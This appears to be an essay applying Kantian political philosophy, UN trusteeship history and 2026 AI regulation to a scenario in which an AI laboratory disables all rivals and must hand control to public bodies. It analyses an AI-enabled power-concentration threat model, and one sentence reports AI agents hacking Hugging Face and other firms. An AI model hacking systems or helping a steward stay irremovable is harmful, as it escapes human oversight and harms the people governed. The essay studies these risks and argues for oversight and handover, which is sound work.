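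The Assembly approved the agreement on 2 December 1950, so it was due to end on 2 December 1960. The UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 962nd Meeting* (1959) records that, a year before that date, the Somalis had no constitution, foreign ministry or central bank. Italian experts still ran five of the nineteen government departments, and the courts had yet to train staff for thirty district offices. The Somali legislature nevertheless asked for independence as soon as possible, and Italy agreed. Ireland's delegate noted that no other trusteeship agreement had a final date, and said Somaliland had shown that such a date could be kept and even brought forward. The UN General Assembly's *Date of the independence of the Trust Territory of Somaliland* (1959) then brought independence forward to 1 July 1960.

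The deadline seems to have encouraged people to prepare. *The process of drafting the 1960 Somali Constitution* (Trunji, 2018) notes that the agreement did not make clear whether Italy or the future Somali government should prepare a constitution. The Italian administration began drafting one anyway, to have it ready in time.

Keeping the date doesn't prove that the country was ready. Voters confirmed the constitution only in June 1961, and in October 1969 army officers overthrew the government. Five more years of trusteeship might have prevented the coup, but by most accounts the Somalis had strongly opposed Italy's return, so they would have spent those years under a government they did not want.

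The same resolution of 1949 set a combined timetable for Libya, which was to become independent as soon as possible and no later than 1 January 1952. Libya consisted of three regions, two under British administration and one under French, and the French delegate called the plan quite unrealistic. Libya became independent on 24 December 1951. Its government also fell to army officers in 1969, seven weeks before Somalia's. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but they offer no evidence that ten years of preparation made a government more durable than two.

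Somaliland differs from the global case in three ways that affect the timetable. First, Italy had a UN mandate and was too weak to defy it, while the laboratory has no mandate and may be strong enough to refuse to hand over power. Second, the draft agreement said that sovereignty belonged to the people of the territory, so everyone knew who would receive power, but the laboratory's successor does not exist yet. Third, Italy could not keep a copy of the government it handed over. A laboratory can keep a copy of its AI system, so its final date must also apply to what it has to delete or stop using.

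### Political tutelage in China

Sun Yat-sen, the founder of China's Nationalist Party, planned for the revolution to move from military rule to a period of tutelage and then to constitutional government. During tutelage, the party would govern on the people's behalf while teaching them to govern themselves.

An early program of Sun's movement allowed six years for this middle stage. Sun's *Fundamentals of National Reconstruction* (1924) replaced the time limit with conditions. A county would become self-governing once it had taken a census, surveyed its land, organized a police force, built roads and trained its people to use their political rights. When every county in more than half the provinces had reached this point, a national assembly would adopt a constitution.

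The Nationalists began tutelage in 1928. A year later the party gave itself a limit of six years, so tutelage should have ended in 1935. By then hardly any counties had met Sun's conditions. The party called a national assembly for November 1936 and then postponed it for a year. Japan launched a full-scale invasion in July 1937, and the assembly did not meet that November either. A constitution took effect on 25 December 1947, during a civil war. The following spring, the assembly gave the president emergency powers that overrode parts of the constitution. These powers remained in force until 1991 on Taiwan, where the Nationalists fled in 1949.

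Some of this delay fits Kant's permission. He does not ask a state to change its constitution while a neighbor may conquer it, and Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931. The threat of conquest is a poor excuse for the missing censuses and police forces, though, because the party governed many of the counties that lacked them. The party had also set its own deadline and could change it, so missing it would not cost the party power. Italy, by contrast, needed the UN's agreement for even one extra year.

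A laboratory in the global case would have less to do than the Nationalists. Most of the people affected already have governments, so the laboratory would need to help those governments set up one agency rather than teach hundreds of millions of people to govern themselves. But it might also be harder to remove, because a laboratory that had stopped everyone else from building a comparable system might have no rivals left. The Nationalists had armed rivals and lost mainland China to one of them.

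### Unpreparedness as a pretext

On 14 December 1960, five months after Somalia's independence, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. No state voted against it, although Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal were among the nine that abstained. In the declaration's third paragraph, the Assembly said that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

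This conflicts with Kant, who lets a ruler keep power until the people gradually become capable of making their own laws. The fifth paragraph leaves little room to reconcile the two by arguing that an honest worry isn't a "pretext". It requires immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of the territories "without any conditions or reservations", in line with their freely expressed will. A colonial power could presumably still take a few months to organize an election, but it could not wait until it thought the voters were educated enough.

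One objection to such a rule comes from the Congo. In early 1960, Belgium agreed to leave within five months, after decades of training very few Congolese for senior posts. The army mutinied within a week of independence, Belgian troops returned, and the richest province tried to secede. Kant feared that haste would cause this kind of collapse. But Belgium had caused much of the unpreparedness, and letting it stay longer for that reason would have rewarded its neglect. A rule like the Assembly's removes the incentive to neglect preparation, at the risk that some transfers go badly.

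Applied to AI, the rule would bar the laboratory from delaying on the ground that the public knows too little about AI to govern it. It is less clear that the rule would bar delay on the ground that there is nobody to hand power to. The Assembly could name each colony's people as the recipient, and independence gave back something that had been theirs. No people ever held the power to decide whether anyone on earth may build a rival AI system, and forty peoples can't each receive it separately. The demand for immediate steps still makes sense for AI, as it did for the colonies, because the laboratory can start helping states on the day it takes control to create a recipient.

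### When waiting costs more than it saves

The length of a justified delay depends on two dangers. Suppose a laboratory must decide when to hand control of an advanced AI to a new public agency. If it hands over too early, the transfer may fail because the agency can't do its job. If it waits, it may become impossible to remove, and then no transfer would take place.

Suppose the risk that the transfer fails is 30 percent today and, as the agency prepares, falls to 20, 14, 11 and 10 percent in years 1 to 4. The risk that the laboratory becomes irremovable starts at zero and grows by 5 percentage points a year. These two outcomes cannot both happen, so their risks can be added. The last two columns show the results if the second risk grows by 12 points a year instead.

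| Year of transfer | Transfer fails | Irremovable, 5 points a year | Total | Irremovable, 12 points a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 12% | 32% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% | 26% | 36% | 47% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 48% | 58% |

With slow growth, year 2 is the best time to hand over. With fast growth, the best time is now.

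Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the first risk by more than it raises the second. Successive years of preparation lower the first risk by 10, 6, 3 and 1 points. If the second risk rises by 5 points a year, waiting is worthwhile for the first two years but not the third. If it rises by more than 10 points a year because the laboratory is becoming harder to remove, even the first year of waiting makes things worse.

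These figures assume that somebody uses the time to prepare. If nobody trains staff or drafts a charter, the risk of failure stays at 30 percent while the other risk keeps growing, and the laboratory should hand over control immediately. The example thus gives some independent support to Kant's demand that a ruler who delays a change keep working toward it.

The result also depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. States might repair a failed agency after a few years, but they could not reverse the second outcome, a laboratory that nobody can remove. If we count that outcome as twice as bad as the first, years 0 and 1 tie for best and year 2 is worse. Someone who thinks a failed transfer could let a lethal system loose would count the first outcome as worse and wait longer.

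All the numbers are invented, so the difference between 24 and 25 percent is not meaningful. Real estimates would be very uncertain, and the laboratory would have a reason to overstate those in the first column.

Kant would also object to the method, because he does not treat right as one risk among others. People are wronged by living under a ruler whom nobody authorized, even in a year when nothing else goes wrong, and the table leaves this out. A laboratory that stayed in control for two years simply because 24 is less than 30 would be treating other people's freedom as a quantity in its own calculation.

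A Kantian could still use the numbers more narrowly, to judge whether the laboratory's delay still avoids haste. Kant allows delay only if haste would defeat the aim of the reform, and a 30 percent chance of failure might be high enough to meet that condition. By year 2, another year of waiting would lower the risk by only three percentage points. The laboratory could then hardly say that it was still avoiding haste, even if it could guarantee that it would never become impossible to remove.

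### Whether fast progress shortens the delay

The example treats each year alike, but AI systems may change a great deal within one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this change with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

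At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year. If the trend continued, a laboratory that took control with a system whose horizon was 27 hours would have one with a horizon of about 2,700 hours two years later, which is more than a year of full-time work. A ten-year term like Somaliland's would contain 33 doublings, and nobody can sensibly project the trend that far.

The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

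Performance on these tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. For the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates are 33 times the figure at OpenAI and 41 times the figure at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam adds that the gap is growing, so performance on real work may lag further behind every year.

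#### The case for a shorter delay

Faster progress alone does not make a laboratory harder to remove, because a laboratory that is six months ahead stays six months ahead if everyone's systems improve at the same rate. But in the global case the laboratory has stopped its rivals, so only its own system improves. After two years, the states that want to replace it might face a system a hundred times as capable by METR's measure, while they still have only the systems they started with. The risk that the laboratory becomes impossible to remove could then grow by 12 points a year instead of 5.

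AI may also speed up the laboratory's work more than the work of the people preparing to replace it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding. Models do worse at tasks that need judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Writing a charter that forty governments can accept looks more like a task that needs judgment. AI might help the agency's engineers learn the system in weeks while the diplomats still needed a year to write the charter.

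#### The case against haste

The laboratory can argue that fast progress makes handing the system over too soon more dangerous. The agency's staff might train on one version and receive another that they don't understand. A more capable system can also do more damage if the staff make a mistake.

How much time this justifies depends on when the extra danger arises. Suppose progress has already made the handover harder than in the first example, so that the risk of failure is 50 percent today and falls to 35, 25, 19 and 16 percent over the next four years of preparation. If the laboratory also becomes harder to remove, adding 5 points of risk each year, the total risk is 50, 40, 35, 34 and 36 percent. The total is now lowest in year 3, so the laboratory has a case for waiting a year longer.

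Suppose instead that each year of progress adds 4 points to the original risk of failure, because the system keeps getting harder to take over. The risk of failure is then 30, 24, 22, 23 and 26 percent, and the totals are 30, 29, 32, 38 and 46 percent. The best time to hand over is now earlier, in year 1. If a transfer becomes more dangerous as the system improves, that is a reason to hand over sooner.

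The laboratory's argument also sets no limit on the delay. If the laboratory may wait because its system is too capable for anyone else to run, it may wait longer next year, when the system is more capable.

#### Stopping the clock

The laboratory can remove much of this problem by not making its system more capable during the delay. The agency would then have time to learn an unchanging system, and the laboratory's advantage would grow more slowly. Evidence of a particular threat could justify an improvement to counter it, but the mere possibility of a secret rival would not justify a general race.

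A steward that asks for time while it keeps building more powerful systems is enlarging the obstacle it gives as its reason for delay, like the ruler who closes the schools. It seems reasonable to infer that Kant's permission to delay requires the steward to stop building such systems, although he never considered power that grows this quickly.

Without the laboratory's help, outsiders would find it hard to tell how fast it was moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of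 the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for a company with competitors, but it would be a much weaker reason for a steward with no competitors left to keep such evidence from the states that have to replace it.

### A timetable for the global case

Suppose the laboratory disables its last rival on 1 January 2030. The timetable below combines conditions with a final date two years later. It is only an illustration, and neither Kant nor the UN documents prescribe it. Each step deals with a named obstacle, because the laboratory may delay only for as long as it needs to remove that obstacle.

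| Deadline | Obstacle | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | None, for decisions that existing states can make | Each country takes over the rules for using the system on its own territory |
| 1 February 2030 | States don't know what the laboratory controls | The laboratory gives them a full list, admits their inspectors and stops making its system more capable |
| 1 April 2030 | The laboratory could change its own deadline | The laboratory and the participating states sign an agreement that fixes the final date |
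| 1 July 2030 | No common body exists | The states open a congress to write its charter, choose an interim committee and receive the laboratory's transfer plan |
| 1 January 2031 | Nobody outside the laboratory can run the system | Engineers chosen by the states run it for a month without the laboratory's managers |
| 1 July 2031 | Nobody can appeal against a decision | A court set up under the charter begins to hear cases and can overrule the laboratory |
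| 1 January 2032 | Any that remain | The laboratory gives up control and every copy of the system that the new body does not let it keep |

The transfer plan is due 18 months before the final date, as it was in Somaliland. Libya set up the institutions of a new state in two years, and an agency with one task should need less time. But the UN had 59 member states in 1949 and now has 193, some of which may prefer that no such agency exist, so two years is a guess. If the laboratory refused to stop improving its system, the final date would have to be much earlier.

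If the congress finishes its charter and the engineers pass their test by March 2031, the laboratory should not keep control until January 2032 just because the agreement allows it. The states can set an earlier date, as the UN did for Somaliland.

Some countries may refuse to take part. The laboratory can't wait for all of them, since a single government could then keep it in power forever. Willing states can begin, and others can join later, much as Kant hoped a federation of republics would expand. The body they form would still lack full public authority over people in the countries that stayed out. But it would have a better claim than the laboratory, because at least some of the people affected would have a say in it.

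The laboratory may ask for an extension but has no vote on it. The participating states can grant one extension of up to six months, and only for a listed obstacle with its own step and deadline. If they refuse, or if the six months run out before the new body is ready, control passes to the interim committee, and the laboratory's engineers work under the committee's instructions. Someone is therefore still in charge of the system after the final date, which removes what would be the laboratory's best reason for ignoring that date.

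## Who judges the delay and who can enforce the duty

A final date limits a steward only if someone else can decide that the date has come and make the steward comply. Kant's rulers have nobody above them who can do this. The permission to delay therefore lets the king who must free the duchy judge for himself whether it can stand on its own, although Kant says in the same essay that holding power "unavoidably corrupts the free judgment of reason" (8:369).

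A director who has run the laboratory's system for two years knows every weakness of the agency that is to replace it, because her staff report them to her. She gets fewer reports about the laboratory's own weaknesses, so she may honestly conclude every year that the agency needs one more. A more scrupulous director would help only a little, since Kant blames the position rather than the character of whoever holds it.

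### Free criticism

Kant's first remedy is to let people say that the ruler is wrong. In "Theory and Practice" (8:304), he calls freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights. He thinks a citizen should assume that the ruler does not want to wrong him. If a law wrongs him anyway, the ruler must have made a mistake or overlooked an effect of the law, and someone has to be free to point this out. A ruler who forbids such criticism acts as if he could never err, and never learns about things he would change if he knew of them.

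*Toward Perpetual Peace* contains a joke on the same theme. Treaties often had secret articles, so Kant adds one requiring states preparing for war to consult philosophers about the conditions of peace (8:368–369). Rulers would find it embarrassing to take lessons from their subjects, so they may consult the philosophers secretly, simply by letting them speak in public. Kant wants rulers to hear the philosophers but doesn't require them to follow the advice.

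A king's critics could see a good deal for themselves, since anyone who visited the duchy could count its judges and soldiers. The laboratory's critics can't tell from outside whether its system has become more capable since last year. Criticism can therefore work on an AI steward only if the steward discloses what its critics need to know. This requirement extends Kant's argument, but it still leaves the steward free to ignore every criticism.

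### Plans that nobody could announce

Kant's second remedy is a test under which an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity (8:381). If I have to hide my plan because everyone would resist it once they knew, they must be resisting because it threatens them all with injustice. One of his examples is a large state whose territory is divided by a small state (8:384). If the large state announced that it meant to annex the small one, other small states would form an alliance, or rival powers would fight over the small state.

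Suppose that in 2028, two years before the laboratory disables its last rival, its directors adopt a plan. They will build a system that can stop everyone else from building one, and then decide for themselves when the world is ready to take over. If they published this plan, governments would probably try to stop them while they still could, so it fails Kant's publicity test. The laboratory may keep its security procedures secret, but not the principle by which it decides when to give up power. Police also have to keep a raid secret, but they can publish the principle that they will search a house without warning if a judge signs a warrant.

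Kant also discusses a ruler who gets out of a promise by treating himself as two people (8:383–384). He made the promise to another state as a sovereign, and he breaks it as his own state's highest official, responsible for its welfare. The laboratory's directors could similarly promise forty countries to hand over control on 1 January 2032, then say in December 2031 that they owe it to their shareholders, or to humanity, to keep it. Kant replies that if a ruler announced this principle beforehand, everyone would avoid him or unite against him.

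Kant himself points out a serious gap in the publicity test (8:385). A plan that can be announced openly is not necessarily just, because someone with decisive power has no need to hide his plans. Once the laboratory has no rivals left, it can say openly that it will stay in control as long as it likes. The test works best before then, when the laboratory can also conceal its plans most easily.

Kant adds a positive version, that plans which need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics (8:386). A timetable with a final date needs publicity to succeed, because states won't recruit engineers and judges for a transfer they haven't heard about. But a swindler also needs publicity to sell worthless shares, so the positive version can hardly be enough on its own.

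### Why subjects may not use force

Kant allows subjects to criticize the sovereign but not to compel him. He argues that if the founders of a state wrote into its constitution that the people may use force against the head of state in certain cases, they would be claiming a lawful power over him. He would then no longer be the head, and they would have failed to found the state they wanted (8:382). A parliament may refuse the government's demands, which Kant calls negative resistance (6:322), but people may not band together to force the government to act.

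This argument protects a head of state. The laboratory isn't one, and the forty countries are not its subjects, so forcing it to keep its date would not be rebellion. On Brecher's reading, however, they might wrong a steward that still met Kant's conditions for delay. The laboratory and the countries would disagree about whether it meets those conditions, so, like the woman with the fence and her neighbor, they need a third party to judge.

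### A court as trustee

Stone Sweet and Palmer (2017), in *A Kantian system of constitutional justice*, include such a judge in a theory built on Kant's. On their account, a people that enacts a constitution with rights places its freedom in trust. Officials may make and enforce law within limits, and a constitutional court acts as trustee. The court supervises all other officials when their acts affect rights, examines their reasons, and strikes down acts whose reasons are not good enough.

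Most constitutional rights allow some limits, and the court applies the principle of proportionality to those limits. Judges who use it usually ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

Stone Sweet and Palmer write about constitutional courts in general, but these questions would suit a dispute about delay well. If the laboratory asked for another year because the agency couldn't yet run the system, a judge could ask what exactly might go wrong and whether another year would make it less likely. She could also ask whether the laboratory could lend the agency its engineers instead. If it could, the request would fail, even if the directors sincerely believed in it.

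A court that overrules the sovereign seems to become the sovereign, which would bring back the problem Kant saw in a right to rebel. Stone Sweet and Palmer can answer that, in their theory, the people enact the constitution and the court controls only officials. A harder objection is that judges also hold power, which corrupts their judgment if Kant is right. They are less exposed to this corruption than the laboratory's directors, because they have to wait for someone to bring a case, explain their rulings, and rely on others to enforce them.

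That last safeguard is weak in the global case, because a laboratory that could defy forty governments could also defy a court they had set up. Stone Sweet and Palmer extend their analysis to transnational systems that protect rights, and judges at the European Court of Human Rights can rule against governments from outside their borders. But that court hears complaints against states, so a patient wronged by a foreign company could not sue the company there.

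### A company under law

Most of these difficulties disappear in the domestic case. Kant forbids subjects to coerce the sovereign, but he does not exempt them from the sovereign's laws, and the company with the hospital beds is a subject. The state can therefore turn a duty that nobody could enforce against a king into an ordinary legal duty. Parliament can enact that the health ministry will set the admission rules from 1 March, that the company must hand over its criteria by then, and that a court will appoint an administrator to run the system if the company refuses. The company may still argue that the ministry isn't ready, but its opinion will count only as evidence.

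Parliament has to act before the company is too useful to confront. If the electricity grid also depends on the company's engineers, a minister may hesitate to send in the administrator. It therefore matters what the law already says about AI developers, and what they have promised. Four questions show how far each current arrangement would help against a steward that wanted to stay:

1. Must the controller disclose what outsiders need in order to judge it?
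2. Can anyone outside the company overrule it?
3. Does the arrangement provide for a transfer of control to a public authority?
4. Does it set a date for that transfer?

Most of these arrangements deal with the safety of AI models, and their drafters were not thinking of companies that had begun to rule other people. A "no" is therefore often not a fault in the arrangement, but it shows what lawmakers would have to add.

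### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring independently, and a committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

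The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord itself had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies and the administration agreed on in early December:

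| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. Their task is also narrow, since they assess only whether a company's controls work as the company intends. An auditor who discovered that a company was refusing to give up power over hospital admissions would report this to a committee of the company's own board. The independent members might act on the report, but nobody outside the company could make them.

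Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's AI task force told the laboratories in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Even BBB National Programs, an American nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, titled its article *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*.

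### The EU's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the European Commission can enforce it against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can request documents and information from a provider and set a deadline, according to its *Article 91* page. Its AI Office can also evaluate a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* considers this power especially significant because the office can request access to the model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts. A provider that refuses access faces a fine.

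The European Commission can then overrule the company. According to its *Article 93* page, it can tell a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first major test may come soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that investigations of the two companies could open in December, after AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms. Fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales. But Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

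The Act lets the Commission take a model off the market but not take it over. In the global case, this power works best against a company that wants to sell its model in Europe. If a laboratory used its system only to stop rivals and offered nothing to European customers, the Commission might have nothing to withdraw. In the domestic case, withdrawal could be too drastic, because patients need the admissions system to keep running under someone else's rules.

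### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Those summaries are useful against a steward because it may never release its best system. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so the state doesn't have to rely only on what managers choose to say.

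New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers later removed this ban. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These auditors will have statutory backing, unlike those under the White House accord.

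All three laws give critics information they can use, which Kant's first remedy requires, but they do much less to compel a developer that has decided to stay in control. California and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Their main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which take in $1 million in less than a day.

SB 53 also orders a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The cluster would fall far short of replacing a leading laboratory, but a state that can run large models itself could more easily take over an admissions system.

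### What the companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. It also said that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. It is unusual for a company to name a condition for giving up its own race. But OpenAI would help another laboratory, not a public authority, and would judge for itself whether the condition had been met.

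Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated these terms, so public officials have some means of enforcing them. The foundation's members were less clearly outsiders, since most also sat on the board of the business.

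Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold special shares that let them elect a majority of the company's board, so they can in time replace the people who run it. The public does not choose the trustees and cannot remove them. The trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. If Anthropic became a steward, the trust might restrain the company's investors, but it would not give the company a public mandate.

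#### Claude's constitution

Under the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gain the power through a process widely recognized as fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether its holders act openly. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those people unnecessary, so it wants Claude to refuse as a soldier might.

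Like a parliament exercising the negative resistance that Kant allows, Claude may refuse and object, but it may not deceive the people who oversee it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Anthropic keeps the final say on safety for now. It says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. It also wants to avoid giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back.

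A rationing system that followed these principles would let the governments that installed it switch it off after the war. But the principles describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and training can fail to produce that behavior. Anthropic can also rewrite them, so they would be a weak protection against the company if its directors decided to train a more obedient model.

### The four answers compared

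The "no" in the last two columns means that the arrangement contains no such provision, not that it forbids a transfer.

| Arrangement | Disclosure | Can outsiders overrule the company? | Transfer to a public authority | Date for the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Mainly to the company's own board | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, to the Commission | Yes, up to withdrawing a model from the EU market | No | No |
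| California's SB 53 | Yes, to the public and the state | No, but the state can fine it | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | No, but the state can fine it | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, with annual audits from 2028 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter and structure | Some, to two attorneys general | Partly, through the foundation and the attorneys general | No, only help for another laboratory | No |
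| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not to the public | Partly, through trustees who elect directors | No | No |
| Claude's constitution | The principles are public | No, although Claude may refuse to help | No | No |

Disclosure has advanced much further than anything else. A working parliament can fill the last two columns for the domestic case by passing a statute, but no legislature can fill them for everyone in the global case. The EU's tool is the most powerful in the table, and it applies only within the EU market.

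### Placing private power under public law

Better company procedures would not close these gaps. As with Facebook's Oversight Board, they can make a firm's decisions less arbitrary without explaining why the firm should be making them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore proposes three principles for bringing such power under public law:

- **Integration.** Bodies that people already accept as lawmakers should make the important rules, through statutes, agency regulations or industry codes that a regulator supervises.
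- **Familiarity.** People should be able to find the rules, read them in plain language and see what has changed and why.
- **Contestation.** Anyone whom a decision affects should get an impartial second look, with reasons and a remedy.

The third principle is the most useful on delay. The reviewer's jurisdiction should not depend on the company's consent, the reviewer needs guaranteed access to the records, and deadlines should be short and public. The paper adds that silence should not count as a denial. Lawmakers could adapt that rule to a transfer of power, so that a steward that missed the deadline for answering a request to hand over control would lose its right to object.

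Like Abiri's public constitution, these proposals aim for people to believe that power over them is rightful. But a Kantian can support public lawmaking and impartial review even if the patients already trust the company.

### When the government is the danger

Governments may misuse AI at least as badly as companies. A government with soldiers, police and an advanced AI system could become much harder to remove than a company with only the AI system. Kant's remark that power corrupts judgment applies to government ministers as much as to company directors.

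*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* itself contains evidence for this worry. It distinguishes thin legality, meaning public and stable rules that officials apply consistently, from thick legality, in which the community also writes the rules and can contest them. It cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legality without guaranteed rights or independent courts still made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate. Putting AI "under law" in the thin sense could therefore make its misuse easier to accept. The paper also warns that agencies can weaken reason-giving, public participation and judicial review when they automate their decisions.

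A dispute in early 2026 shows why some people would rather leave certain decisions with a company. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Someone who thinks the company was right about surveillance could still be uneasy that the limits on a government's power depended on a private contract. A statute against such surveillance would protect people even if the next supplier had no objections.

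For a Kantian, the danger of misuse is a reason to be careful about who receives control. If a president demanded that the company hand the admissions system to his own staff, so that they could both write and apply the rules, the result would be closer to despotism than to a republic. Parliament should make the rules, the ministry should apply them, and judges should be able to overrule both the ministry and the company.

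The company can argue in court that an order to hand over control is unlawful, but it cannot keep control just because it expects the government to govern badly. Any steward could say that, and the company would again be judging its own case. Kant would require it to obey even a fairly unjust government.

The company's position changes if the government closes the courts and starts using the admissions system to deny treatment to its opponents. On Ripstein's view, such a regime would be barbaric and no longer a state, so the company would have no duty to hand over the system. The company would still have no right to govern the patients. It could keep admitting them under the last rules that a lawful parliament had approved, and leave any new rules to the next lawful parliament.
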